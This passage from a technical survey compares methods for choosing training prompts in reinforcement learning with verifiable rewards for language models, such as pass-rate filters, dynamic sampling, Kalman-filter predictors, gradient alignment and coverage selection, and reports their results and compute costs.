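Training a 7B model on prompts in the 0.3 to 0.7 band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. The paper's headline gain of 12 points on AMC, a set of competition problems, is relative to the model before any reinforcement learning. The gain over ordinary GRPO was 4.8 points.

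Filters that removed only easy problems or only hard ones scored 23.8% to 25.9%, worse than no filter. Bae and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. But scores dropped even when the filter removed only problems the model always solved, or only those it never solved, and such problems should contribute almost nothing to training. So some of the one- or two-point differences in these results are probably noise. The average includes the 3B model's AIME scores, which move in steps of about 3.3 points because the set has only 30 problems.

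The filter also produced a curriculum without manual ordering. The model in training kept solving around 50% of the problems in each batch, while the starting model would have solved fewer and fewer of them. Filtering once before training, by keeping problems with pass rates of 0.2 to 0.8, gave only 26.3% when the pass rates came from the starting model and 28.4% when they came from a larger model.

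### Generating first and discarding afterwards

The most compute-intensive way to get mixed groups is to generate rollouts and discard the groups that aren't mixed. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, calls this dynamic sampling. It requires the number of correct answers in each group to be above 0 and below G, and it samples more prompts until enough groups qualify. If a share q of groups is mixed, filling a batch with B mixed groups requires generating about B/q groups, so the compute needed rises as the model learns to solve more of its training prompts. Bae and colleagues' narrower bands require even more compute. The 0.4 to 0.6 band needed the fewest updates to overtake ordinary GRPO, but it discarded so many rollouts that training took longer overall.

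Dynamic sampling gives every prompt the same number of attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training toward a narrow band of moderately difficult prompts, because hard prompts seldom produce an accepted answer in a small group. It instead adapts the number of rollouts to each prompt. A prompt with a 5% pass rate needs about 45 rollouts for a 90% chance of at least one accepted answer. This takes a lot of compute, but may be worthwhile for prompts that the developers particularly want the model to learn.

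In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with groups of 8 raised the training objective but not accuracy on the task. The paper's explanation is that the method can remove correct answers and leave worse ones to compare. DAPO's rule drops whole groups rather than individual answers, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, but the result still shows that the training objective can rise without the model improving.

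A developer can also discard individual rollouts. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) presents PODS, which generates a large group of rollouts and trains on the subset with the greatest variance in reward. The paper proves that this subset always consists of some number of the highest-reward rollouts and some number of the lowest. Suppose the verifier accepts 3 of 32 rollouts and the developer wants to keep 8. PODS keeps the 3 accepted rollouts and any 5 rejected ones, which raises the variance from 0.085 to 0.234. The update then processes 8 rollouts instead of 32, but the model still has to generate all 32. PODS also doesn't help when every rollout in the group has the same reward.

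### Predicting the pass rate before generation

Another approach uses less compute by estimating each prompt's pass rate from earlier training rollouts and generating new ones only for promising prompts. GRESO, the simplest of these methods, uses a prompt's past rewards to skip prompts that are likely to give another group of rollouts with identical rewards.

MoPPS estimates each prompt's pass rate with a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β act as running counts of successes and failures. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in the RLHF objective.) Both counts start at 1. After k rollouts, of which the verifier accepts s, the method replaces α with λα + s and β with λβ + k − s, where λ is below 1 so that older results count less. If λ is 0.5 and the verifier accepts 2 of 8 rollouts, the counts become 2.5 and 6.5, and the estimated pass rate is 2.5/9, or 28%. If it accepts 6 of 8 on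 the next visit, the estimate rises to 58%. MoPPS favors prompts with estimated pass rates near 50%, with some randomness so that it also selects prompts whose pass rates are uncertain.

*MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps similar counts but scores each prompt by its chance of giving a mixed group, averaged over the distribution of possible pass rates. For groups of 8, a prompt with counts of 1 and 1 scores 0.78, while one with counts of 9 and 9 scores 0.98. Both have an estimated pass rate of 50%, but only the second estimate is based on evidence.

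These records help only if the same prompts are reused. For datasets with millions of problems, Mahrooghi and colleagues train a selector, a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model that predicts √(p(1 − p)) for each problem it is given. It scores 8 random candidates and usually picks the highest, but with probability 0.2 it picks one at random. The selector is trained on the rollouts from the chosen problems, so the random picks let it keep learning about problems it would otherwise skip.

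The Goldilocks paper compares its selector with PCL, an earlier method that predicts the pass rate and picks problems near a target. PCL kept the average reward closer to 50%, but the Goldilocks selector produced far fewer groups in which every attempt got the same reward. A batch can average 50% because half its problems are trivial and half are impossible, so a developer who monitors only the average may not notice these groups.

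### One predictor step by step

*Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) treats the pass rate p as a quantity that changes while the method measures it. The method uses a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings. The filter works with the log-odds ψ = log[p/(1 − p)], which can take any real value, as a normal distribution requires. For each prompt, it stores an estimate of ψ and a variance P that represents the estimate's uncertainty.

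Suppose the current estimate is a pass rate of 25%, so ψ = −1.10, with P = 0.5 and groups of 8 rollouts.

1. The policy changes, so the filter adds an amount Q to the variance of every prompt, including those outside the batch. Q is proportional to the size of the change in the model's parameters. If Q = 0.1, P rises to 0.6.
2. The model generates 8 rollouts and the verifier accepts 4. The observed pass rate is 50%, which has log-odds of 0.
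3. The filter estimates the noise in that reading as R = 1/(8 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.67.
4. It compares its own uncertainty with the noise to get the gain, K = P/(P + R) = 0.6/1.27 = 0.47.
5. It moves the estimate 47% of the way toward the reading, from −1.10 to −0.58, which is a pass rate of 36%. The variance falls to (1 − K)P = 0.32.

If the policy had changed much more, with Q = 2, the gain would have been 0.79 and the new estimate 44%. MoPPS, by contrast, discounts old results at the same rate no matter how much the policy has changed.

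To choose a batch, the method scores each prompt by averaging p(1 − p) over its distribution and takes the prompts with the highest scores. Uncertainty can raise or lower this score depending on the estimate, although Zhu and colleagues state that it always raises it. A variance of 1 raises the score of a prompt estimated at 95% from 0.048 to 0.062, but lowers the score of one estimated at 50% from 0.25 to 0.21. This is useful because a prompt's variance grows with every update that passes without a new measurement, so the method gradually becomes more likely to retry prompts that the model seemed to have mastered or failed long ago.

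The estimates were off by about 0.15 on average, compared with about 0.40 for MoPPS. Replacing the changing Q with a constant lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on a small model.

### Savings in rollouts

Predictors use far fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling. In Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, dynamic sampling used between 1.0 and 2.3 million rollouts, depending on the model, while the Kalman method used 296,000, which is 71% to 87% fewer. But uniform sampling also used 296,000, so the method didn't save any rollouts compared with ordinary training for the same number of steps. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, uniform sampling and each predictor used 563,000 rollouts, while dynamic sampling used about 2.25 million. Training a 4B model took 81 GPU-hours with MaPP, 90 with uniform sampling and 209 with dynamic sampling.

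A predictor can save rollouts over ordinary training only if the model reaches a given accuracy in fewer steps. On OpenMathReasoning, which has more than 3 million problems, Mahrooghi and colleagues' selector matched ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with 28% to 64% fewer steps across five models. On Polaris, which has about 50,000 problems, it took 26% to 78% fewer steps. These comparisons account for the selector's compute, since one of the eight GPUs ran it and the policy trained on batches an eighth smaller. Ren and colleagues report that MaPP reached uniform sampling's accuracy on mathematics about 2.5 to 2.8 times as fast, though it also changes the advantages, not just the choice of prompts.

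### Gains in final accuracy

Zhu and colleagues compared five methods on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Uniform sampling | GRESO | MoPPS | Kalman | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.1 | 28.9 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.9 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.1 | 47.5 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 55.4 |

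The gain of more than 11 points on the 7B model is unusual. Zhu and colleagues note that other methods degraded during training on this model, which means that much of the gap reflects training stability. When Ren and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset, MaPP beat uniform sampling by 2.6 points on somewhat different benchmarks.

MaPP's results also show how easily a gain from another change can be mistaken for a gain from selection. In GRPO, an accepted answer's advantage depends on how many others in its group happen to be accepted. MaPP instead uses an average over the groups the model might have produced. On the MATH benchmark with a 4B model, MaPP's selection rule alone added 1.6 points to ordinary GRPO, the averaged advantages alone added 2.7, and the two together added 3.4. MoPPS, without the averaged advantages, added 2.8. MaPP's selection rule was therefore worse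 than MoPPS's in this test, and MaPP's overall lead came from the change to the advantages.

Mahrooghi and colleagues report the best-controlled gains on OpenMathReasoning, where they tuned GRPO first and evaluated on 5,000 held-out problems. Their selector raised accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 points across the five models. For one model, they repeated the comparison with four random seeds, and accuracy was 44.5% with the selector and 40.3% without it, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6. On Polaris, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and MoPPS beat the selector by 2.9 points on the largest model. These comparisons all stop after a fixed number of steps, so they don't show whether ordinary GRPO would have caught up with longer training.

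### Estimates that go stale

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, argue that it largely does catch up. They trained a 1.5B mathematics model using several ways to estimate a prompt's difficulty, including a Bayesian method like MoPPS, the prompt's last measured failure rate, and the model's own judgement. Every method selected prompts with an estimated failure rate of 50%, and they checked the estimates against 8 fresh rollouts from the current policy.

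Two independent sets of fresh rollouts differed by about 0.17 on average, which sets a floor for the error. The existing methods were off by more than 0.25. Their errors began to grow after roughly 40 training steps, as the policy moved away from the one that had produced the data. Many of the prompts they selected as moderate were very easy or very hard.

Most of the methods still sped up training. But on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, final accuracy was 67.4% with random selection and between 67.9% and 69.8% with the estimators. Zhou and colleagues' estimator predicted difficulty most accurately, but training with it reached 69.8%, no better than asking the model to judge difficulty. This suggests that better estimates mainly help a model learn faster, at least for this model and benchmark.

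DARE updates stale pass-rate estimates by reweighting old rollouts instead of generating new ones. It stores each rollout with the probability that the policy gave it at the time. When it needs a new estimate, it weights each stored rollout by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, within limits. The estimated pass rate is the total weight of the accepted rollouts divided by the total weight of all the rollouts. Suppose a prompt has four stored rollouts, one accepted and three rejected. If the accepted answer is now three times as likely as before and the others are unchanged, the weights are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the estimated pass rate rises from 25% to 3/6, or 50%. The estimate can't account for a kind of solution that none of the stored rollouts contains.

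To raise final accuracy, DARE also changes how the model trains on each prompt. Easy prompts get 4 rollouts and a small length penalty, moderate prompts get 8 rollouts, and hard prompts get 16, some of which include a past successful answer as a hint. With the full method, the 1.5B model reached 72.6% on MATH-500, compared with 67.4% for ordinary GRPO, and used slightly fewer tokens.

One of the paper's results seems to contradict its claim that selection adds little. In an ablation on a 7B model, selection alone raised average accuracy by 8.3 points, compared with 10.0 for the full method. However, the GRPO baseline has the same scores as the 1.5B model on three of the four benchmarks, to the precision given. Some of the gain may therefore come from the difference in model size, and the MATH-500 comparison is better evidence. A dedicated test is needed to determine whether selection beats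 uniform sampling at a matched budget.

### Filters that developers report

Technical reports from 2026 show that developers widely follow this principle but use different thresholds. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on models with up to a trillion parameters, describes the least restrictive filter, a dynamic sampler that removes groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail. Each step trains on 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Generating rollouts accounted for 44% of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning cost.

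Other papers select prompts by pass rate before training. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents for data analysis, runs 8 rollouts per prompt and keeps prompts with pass rates from 0.1 to 0.8, or 1 to 6 accepted rollouts. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), which trains a model for scientific tasks, also uses 8 rollouts. It ranks examples by how close their success rate is to an intermediate value, keeps 2,000 for each task, and then applies dynamic sampling during training.

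*QUBRIC* (2026) keeps prompts with pass rates from 20% to 50% and, unusually, tests this choice. Removing the filter lowered the score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard by 6.8 points. A band of 10% to 30% gave the weakest results of the bands tested, but it also cut the data from about 8,000 examples to 3,500, so the test doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of quantity. The paper concludes that having a filter matters much more than its exact limits, which is consistent with the variance curve being flat in the middle.

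Developers differ most over prompts that the model never solves. VeriGraph drops them, while *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples its 5,000 training tasks evenly across measured success rates from 0% to 80%. *P1-VL* (2026), on a model for physics olympiad problems, removes problems with a pass rate above 0.7. It inspects those at zero, because a problem nobody solves may be very hard or malformed, and uses another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to recover the usable ones. This is one of the few filters here that checks whether a prompt is correct as well as informative, but it would still miss a wrong reference answer that the model sometimes matches.

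A measured pass rate of zero is also weak evidence that the model can't solve a prompt. A model with a true pass rate of 5% fails all 8 attempts 66% of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured how much this uncertainty matters by repeating a difficulty filter with five random seeds on 1,023 prompts. Removing the 218 prompts that all five runs flagged eliminated only 5% of the expected mixed groups, since most of those prompts had a measured pass rate of zero. Removing the 404 prompts that at least one run flagged eliminated 28%. A developer who filters on a single run can't tell which flagged prompts another run would have kept.

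Measuring pass rates again during training helps with both noise and staleness. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) filters its data before training, then filters what remains using intermediate versions of the model. It saves some computation by stopping early, since one success shows that a pass rate is above zero.

For some coding tasks that the model already solves often, MiMo-V2.6 computes the training reward by multiplying the test result by two scores from a grader, one for the quality of the code and one for the quality of the work that led to it. Failed solutions still earn zero, but passing solutions can earn different amounts, so rewards can still vary within a group where every solution passes. A developer whose reward distinguishes between passing solutions can therefore keep easy prompts that a pass-rate filter would discard.

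## Choosing by statistical fit: learning curves, gradients and coverage

A pass rate measures how well a model does on one prompt at one moment. It doesn't show whether more training would help with that prompt, whether improvement would carry over to the tasks developers care about, or whether another prompt in the training set already teaches the same thing. Several methods try to fill these gaps by comparing each sample with a reference, such as an average learning curve, the gradient on a set of target problems, or the samples already chosen.

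### Perplexity

The simplest comparison comes from supervised training. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

A text's perplexity rises as the model gives its tokens lower probabilities, and it is 10 if every token gets a probability of one tenth. Developers who prune supervised data may keep the texts with the highest perplexity, because the model has the most to learn from them. Or they may keep texts near the middle, which leaves out both garbled text and text the model already predicts well.

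*LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *IRDS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) each propose another selection method and use perplexity as a baseline for RLVR. Each compares training on a subset selected by perplexity with training on a random subset of the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column shows LIMR, a method based on learning curves. Each paper uses its own benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

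| Source and model | Random | Highest perplexity | Middle perplexity | LIMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (LearnAlign), Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.6 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 39.0 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 47.4 | 45.9 |
| Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 58.2 |
| Same, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.1 | 54.2 |
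| Same, Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 29.4 | 30.9 | 31.1 | 32.6 |
| Li and colleagues (IRDS), Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Same, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.5 | 45.1 | 46.7 | 50.2 |
| Same, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 20.8 | 21.4 | 21.5 |

Both perplexity rules beat random selection in six of the nine comparisons, usually by less than 2 points. The benefit also varies by subject. In *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), training on the seven mathematics problems with the highest perplexity gave 60.0% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for seven random ones. Training on the ten medical questions with the highest perplexity gave 44.0%, compared with 45.3% for ten random ones.

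Perplexity probably transfers poorly because RLVR trains on the model's own rollouts rather than on the scored text. Supervised training makes the scored text more likely, so high perplexity means the model has something to learn from it. In RLVR, a question can have high perplexity just because its wording is unusual. The LearnAlign paper adds that supervised training often benefits from harder examples, while reinforcement learning needs examples that match the model's current ability.

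Scoring by perplexity can also take a lot of compute. The IRDS paper reports that scoring about 40,000 problems this way took 48 GPU-hours, compared with 56 for its own, much more elaborate method.

### Learning curves

LIMR, an RLVR selection method from 2025, trains the model on the whole pool for several epochs (passes through the data) and records each sample's reward throughout. It then favours samples whose reward curves lie close to the pool's average curve. The idea is that the model improves on these samples in step with its overall progress.

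Suppose the average reward over three epochs is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. A sample with rewards of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 stays close to this curve, with squared differences that add up to 0.005. For a sample with rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.7, they add up to 0.19, so it ranks much lower, even though its reward rose by more than twice as much. The average curve depends on what is in the pool. If most of the prompts are easy, the average starts high and stays flat, and the samples that fit it best are easy ones. If the pool mixes two very different domains, the average may not describe either one.

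LIMR beat random selection in seven of the nine comparisons above, but it requires training on the full pool before selecting a subset. The LearnAlign paper reports that LIMR's selection from a pool of about 17,000 mathematics problems took 42.3 hours on a single GPU, the same as ordinary training on the full pool. LIMR can therefore save compute only if developers reuse the subset.

*Beyond Solvability* uses a sample's own improvement as the signal. Its method, TrajVal, trains a copy of the model on a small random part of the pool. It then measures the reward on every task in the pool, once with the original model and once with the trained copy. The score is

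(1 − early reward) × max(0, late reward − early reward).

If two tasks both start at a pass rate of 0.2 and the first reaches 0.7, its score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If the second reaches only 0.25, its score is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A pass-rate filter applied before training would treat them the same.

TrajVal uses the scores to decide how often to sample each task. It raises them to the power 0.3, which turns the tenfold difference in the example into a twofold one. It also sets a minimum weight of 0.05 so that no task drops out of training.

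The main evidence for learnability comes from a study in which researchers trained a 1.7B model on 2,048 mathematics tasks for 20 epochs. They classed 847 tasks, or 41%, as learnable. Of the rest, the model had already mastered 659, failed to learn 527 and got worse at 15. Training on the learnable tasks alone reached the same final accuracy as training on the full pool, in 3.6 times fewer steps.

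The labels came from the full 20-epoch curves rather than a low-compute probe, so this result assumes information that would not normally be available before training. Nearly all of the excluded tasks also had pass rates close to the ceiling or the floor, so a pass-rate filter would have removed many of them anyway.

A second experiment separates learnability from the pass rate. The researchers divided the tasks into three groups by starting pass rate, then split each group into halves with larger and smaller gains but the same average starting pass rate. In mathematics, the larger-gain half led to higher peak accuracy in every group:

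| Average starting pass rate | Smaller-gain half | Larger-gain half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| 17% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| 68% | 38.7% | 39.8% |

The differences on logic puzzles were in the same direction, ranging from 0.4 to 2.8 points. In mathematics, the effect was largest for problems that the model almost never solved at first, which many pass-rate filters discard. Some of these problems are evidently worth keeping, and a short training run can help identify them.

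The full method's gains are smaller. Compared with uniform sampling, TrajVal raised peak accuracy by 1.3 to 1.4 points in mathematics and by 0.8 to 2.1 points in logic. For the 1.7B model in mathematics, peak accuracy rose from 39.7% with uniform sampling to 41.1% with TrajVal, but a version without the improvement term, which used only the starting reward, reached 40.8%. In logic, the two versions tied. Another table lists a peak of 40.4% for what appear to be the same TrajVal settings, so differences of half a point mean little. The improvement term seems to help more with speed. TrajVal matched the best accuracy of uniform sampling in 66% of the steps, compared with 86% for the starting reward alone.

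The paper describes the probe's overhead as small because it uses only 512 tasks, about 3% of the pool. However, the probe trains on them for 20 epochs, which is 160 steps at 64 tasks per step, while the main mathematics run takes 271. TrajVal saved fewer than 100 steps, so the probe took more steps than it saved in a single run. The probe makes more sense when developers can reuse the scores. Scores from the 1.7B model helped a 4B model reach its baseline's best accuracy in 66% of the steps, close to the 60% it needed with its own scores.

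The probe also misses useful tasks. It gave the minimum weight to about 30% of the tasks that the full study had classed as steady learners. A rare kind of task may not appear among the 512, and if the trained copy doesn't improve on it, TrajVal will treat it as hard to learn. A rise in reward also doesn't show whether the reference answer is right.

### Gradients

Gradient methods estimate what a sample would do for other problems. Let J be the average reward on a set of reference problems, G the gradient of J, and gᵢ the policy gradient on prompt i. A small training step on that prompt moves the parameters by η·gᵢ, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the average reward then changes by

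J(θ + η·gᵢ) − J(θ) ≈ η · (gᵢ · G).

The inner product gᵢ · G multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds up the results. Training on the prompt should improve performance on the reference problems if the inner product is positive, make no difference if it is zero, and hurt performance if it is negative.

Most methods instead use cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients. Suppose the model has only two parameters and G is (1, 0). A prompt with gradient (0.3, 0.1) has an inner product of 0.3 with G and a cosine of 0.95. A prompt with gradient (1, 2) has a larger inner product, 1, but a cosine of only 0.45, because most of its update goes in another direction.

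Short answers tend to produce gradients with larger norms, which is one reason to prefer the cosine to the inner product. The LearnAlign paper found that ranking by the inner product selected prompts with much shorter answers and gave worse results.

LearnAlign compares each prompt's gradient with those of all the other prompts in the training pool, rather than with a separate set of reference problems. It multiplies each similarity by the reward variance, p(1 − p), of both prompts. A prompt's score is the average of these products, so the highest-scoring prompts are moderately difficult and typical of the pool. A 3B model trained on 1,000 problems that LearnAlign selected from about 17,000 averaged 42.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 34.8% for a random subset and 44.9% for the full pool.

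Selection took 8.9 hours and training 2.4, for a total of 11.3 hours, compared with 42.3 for the full pool. Most of the reduction came from stopping after 250 steps. Training on the selected subset did beat training on the full pool on three mathematics benchmarks, but only after 2,000 steps, nearly as many as the 2,174 in the full run.

A method that selects prompts to match the training pool will reproduce the pool's faults. If most of the pool is irrelevant, for example, typical prompts will be irrelevant too. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small, trusted validation set as the reference. Every 10 training steps, it recomputes the validation gradient, scores a fresh batch of candidates by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the validation gradient, and trains on the top-scoring quarter or less.

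They tested it in three settings where pass rates could mislead. The table gives average accuracy on held-out test problems.

| Setting | Random | Pass rate nearest 50% | LearnAlign | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards on half of the problems | 37.2% | 15.2% | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Only 12% of problems from the target task | 10.4% | 15.2% | 28.2% | 34.0% |
| Large, uncurated web collection | 45.0% | 44.3% | 45.0% | 47.1% |

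In the first setting, half of the training problems were rewarded at random, with a 50% chance of passing whatever the answer. Their pass rate stays near 50% however long the model trains, so the pass-rate rule tends to select them. They made up 82% of its selection at the start and 87% after 100 steps. Random rewards push the model in no particular direction on average, so the gradient from these problems seldom aligns with the validation gradient. They made up only 18% of GradAlign's initial selection, though this later rose to 30%. The experiment doesn't show whether GradAlign would also avoid problems with wrong reference answers, which reward the same mistake every time and so produce a consistent gradient.

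The second setting mixed 4,000 problems from Countdown, a number puzzle, with 30,000 other problems. GradAlign's validation set contained only Countdown problems, and 93% of its first selection came from Countdown. Even with 10 validation problems, GradAlign reached 32.7% accuracy. A developer who knew each problem's source could have trained on the Countdown problems directly, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

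The web collection had about 808,000 problems, many of them too easy to be useful. GradAlign's advantage over random selection was much smaller here, averaging 2.1 points and only 0.2 on one benchmark.

GradAlign increases training compute by about 65% because it generates answers and computes gradients for candidates that it then discards. The increase is this small partly because the experiments used 128 rollouts for each selected problem but only 16 for each candidate. With 16 rollouts for both, selection would take about four times as much compute as training, according to the paper's simpler formula.

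The scores are also noisy. When Yang and colleagues computed them twice from separate rollouts, the correlation between the two sets was 0.30 with 32 rollouts per problem and 0.79 with 512. GradAlign can tolerate some noise because it only has to pick a better-than-average group of problems, but any single problem's score isn't very informative.

The validation set is the main weak point. Yang and colleagues warn that a set drawn from general knowledge questions would steer selection toward the wrong problems if the goal were competition mathematics. Moderate differences between the validation set and the goal seem to be acceptable, since a set from one year's mathematics competition helped with harder competitions from later years.

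The theoretical argument for GradAlign is also weaker when a verifier gives partial credit. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the length of a prompt's expected gradient but not its direction. Yang and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 where the direction changes too.

### Coverage

The methods so far can all score every sample and keep the highest-scoring ones, but this can waste much of the budget on near-duplicates. If a pool contains 50 versions of the same algebra problem and the model solves each half the time, a ranking by pass rate puts all 50 at the top. After training on a few of them, the model has little left to learn from the rest, but their scores don't reflect this because they were computed separately. Coverage methods evaluate the selected set as a whole, so a sample's value depends on which others are in the set.

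Tang and colleagues do this in the first, offline stage of their method, DEPO. They represent each problem by the model's internal activations, compute the similarity between every pair, and look for a subset whose similarity matrix has a large determinant. For two problems with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it falls from 0.96 when s is 0.2 to 0.10 when s is 0.95. The objective also uses PageRank, the web-search algorithm, to favour problems that resemble many others and keep outliers from filling the subset. DEPO generates rollouts only after this pruning, and it samples the final subset mostly from problems of medium difficulty.

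With 20% of the data, DEPO's offline stage came within 0.6 points of training on all the data for all three models, and beat LIMR by 3 to 4 points. But in the IRDS paper's experiments, it did slightly worse than LIMR on two of three models. Those experiments used different models and data, but the reversal is a reason to be careful with rankings from papers that introduce one of the methods compared.

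IRDS combines coverage with information from the verifier. It describes each problem with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features people can often recognise, such as circle geometry or divisor counting. It groups these features into 256 clusters, then gives more weight to problems with intermediate pass rates and to kinds of content where the model's failures exceed the coverage those problems already provide.

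Each problem becomes a vector φ, and IRDS adds problems one at a time. The gain from adding a problem is

log(1 + φᵀA⁻¹φ),

where A records the directions that the chosen problems already cover. Suppose A starts as the identity matrix and the first problem has a squared length of 4. Its gain is log 5 = 1.61. An exact duplicate would then add only log(1 + 4/5) = 0.59. A problem with half the squared length but in a completely new direction would add log 3 = 1.10, so IRDS would choose it over the duplicate.

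On Qwen3-4B, IRDS reached 67.0%, compared with 60.4% for ranking problems individually by difficulty times trainability. The differences on the other two models were 3.0 and 1.4 points. This is the most direct evidence here for choosing problems as a set instead of ranking them individually, although each figure comes from a single training run.

The same experiments show that selecting for coverage can also do worse than the simple ranking. When the researchers kept the coverage objective but left out whitening, the step that uses pass rates to adjust the distances between problems, accuracy on Qwen3-4B fell to 57.8%. The other two models showed the same pattern. Removing only the extra weight on difficult problems did less damage, leaving accuracy on Qwen3-4B at 63.8%. Coverage helps only if the distances between problems reflect what the model needs to learn.

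In one of the paper's examples, IRDS selected a question about the sum of a number's digits and rejected a question about probability as nearly the same, although the mathematics was quite different. The model had failed both questions in all eight attempts, and both were multiple-choice with five lettered options.

IRDS took 56 GPU-hours to select data for Qwen3-4B, mostly to generate eight rollouts for each of about 40,000 problems. This was a tenth of the compute LIMR used in the same comparison, but not much less than the 66 GPU-hours of training that followed. IRDS also measures the model's failures only once, before training, so the measurements become outdated as the model changes.

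Wu and colleagues designed SHIFT for pools without reference answers. The model answers each question once, and SHIFT measures how much the model's internal state changes from the start to the end of its reasoning. It gives questions with larger changes higher scores, treating the change as a sign of usefulness. It selects the highest-scoring question first, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest product of score and distance from the nearest question already chosen. Developers need to label only the selected questions.

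The evidence that a large shift predicts usefulness is limited. Wu and colleagues trained a model separately on each of ten mathematics problems, five with the largest shifts and five with the smallest. Every large-shift problem produced a bigger gain than any small-shift problem. Comparing only the extremes may make the relationship look stronger than it is across the whole pool.

They also tested the two parts of SHIFT separately, using 10 medical questions chosen from about 10,000. Ranking by shift alone gave 47.8% accuracy, coverage alone gave 47.5%, and the combination gave 50.4%. With 20 questions, the combination beat ranking alone by only 0.8 points. Coverage based on ordinary text embeddings of the questions gave only 43.9% with 10 questions, worse than random selection. As with IRDS, how distance was measured mattered at least as much as spreading the questions out.

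Coverage methods also spread the selection across whatever the pool contains, including off-topic or malformed problems, which can look valuable because they are unlike everything else. DEPO's preference for typical problems reduces this risk, but in a pool like the Countdown mixture, most of the typical problems would still be irrelevant. To cover a particular task well, developers have to specify it, for instance with a validation set like GradAlign's.

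## Choosing by agreement and model confidence

Most of the selection methods described so far depend on reference answers. A developer can compute agreement and confidence from the model's output alone, even for questions that have no reference answer.

The case for such signals gets stronger as models improve, because the problems worth training on get harder and fewer people can write reliable answers to them. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable reference answers become increasingly infeasible to obtain as models reach or surpass human expertise in a field.

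### Measuring agreement

To measure agreement, the developer samples N rollouts for a prompt and extracts their final answers. If n_a rollouts give the answer a, then

majority share = max over a of n_a / N,

answer entropy = −Σ (n_a / N) · log(n_a / N).

Suppose 8 rollouts give three different answers 5, 2 and 1 times. The majority share is 5/8, or 62.5%. The entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.29 + 0.35 + 0.26 = 0.90, on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 2.08 (all different). Entropy also reflects how the minority splits. If the other three rollouts agreed with each other, the majority share would still be 62.5%, but the entropy would fall to 0.66. (Researchers speak of a majority even when the most common answer has less than half of the votes.)

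These formulas require answers that a program can compare. For free text, *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups answers by meaning and gives each rollout a reward equal to its group's share of all rollouts. In the example, the rewards would be 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, instead of the 1, 0 and 0 that a majority vote gives.

A model can also agree with itself because of some quirk in a question's wording. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, therefore check agreement across rephrased questions. The model answers the original question and a reworded version, and the most common answer to each becomes the pseudo-label for the other:

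reward of rollout i = 1 if its answer equals the majority answer to the rephrased question, and 0 otherwise.

If the rollouts for the reworded question most often gave the answer that came second in the example, the 2 original rollouts with that answer would earn the reward and the 5 with the majority answer would earn nothing.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect agreement to track truth. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each rollout is independently right with probability ρ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that if ρ is above one half, the chance of a wrong majority among m rollouts is at most

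exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

When each rollout has a probability ρ = 0.6 of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time with 9 rollouts and about 95% of the time with 65. When many answers are possible, the right one can win with far less than half of the votes, because the wrong votes tend to be split among different answers.

Under the same formula, majority voting can also increase errors. With ρ = 0.4, the majority is wrong 73% of the time with 9 rollouts and 95% of the time with 65. The extra samples make the vote more stable but not more accurate, and Wang and colleagues note that a developer generally can't detect this case without outside labels.

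### Measuring confidence

Confidence signals need only one rollout. Let p_t be the model's probability distribution at token t of an answer with T tokens, y_t the token it produced, and V the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The common measures are

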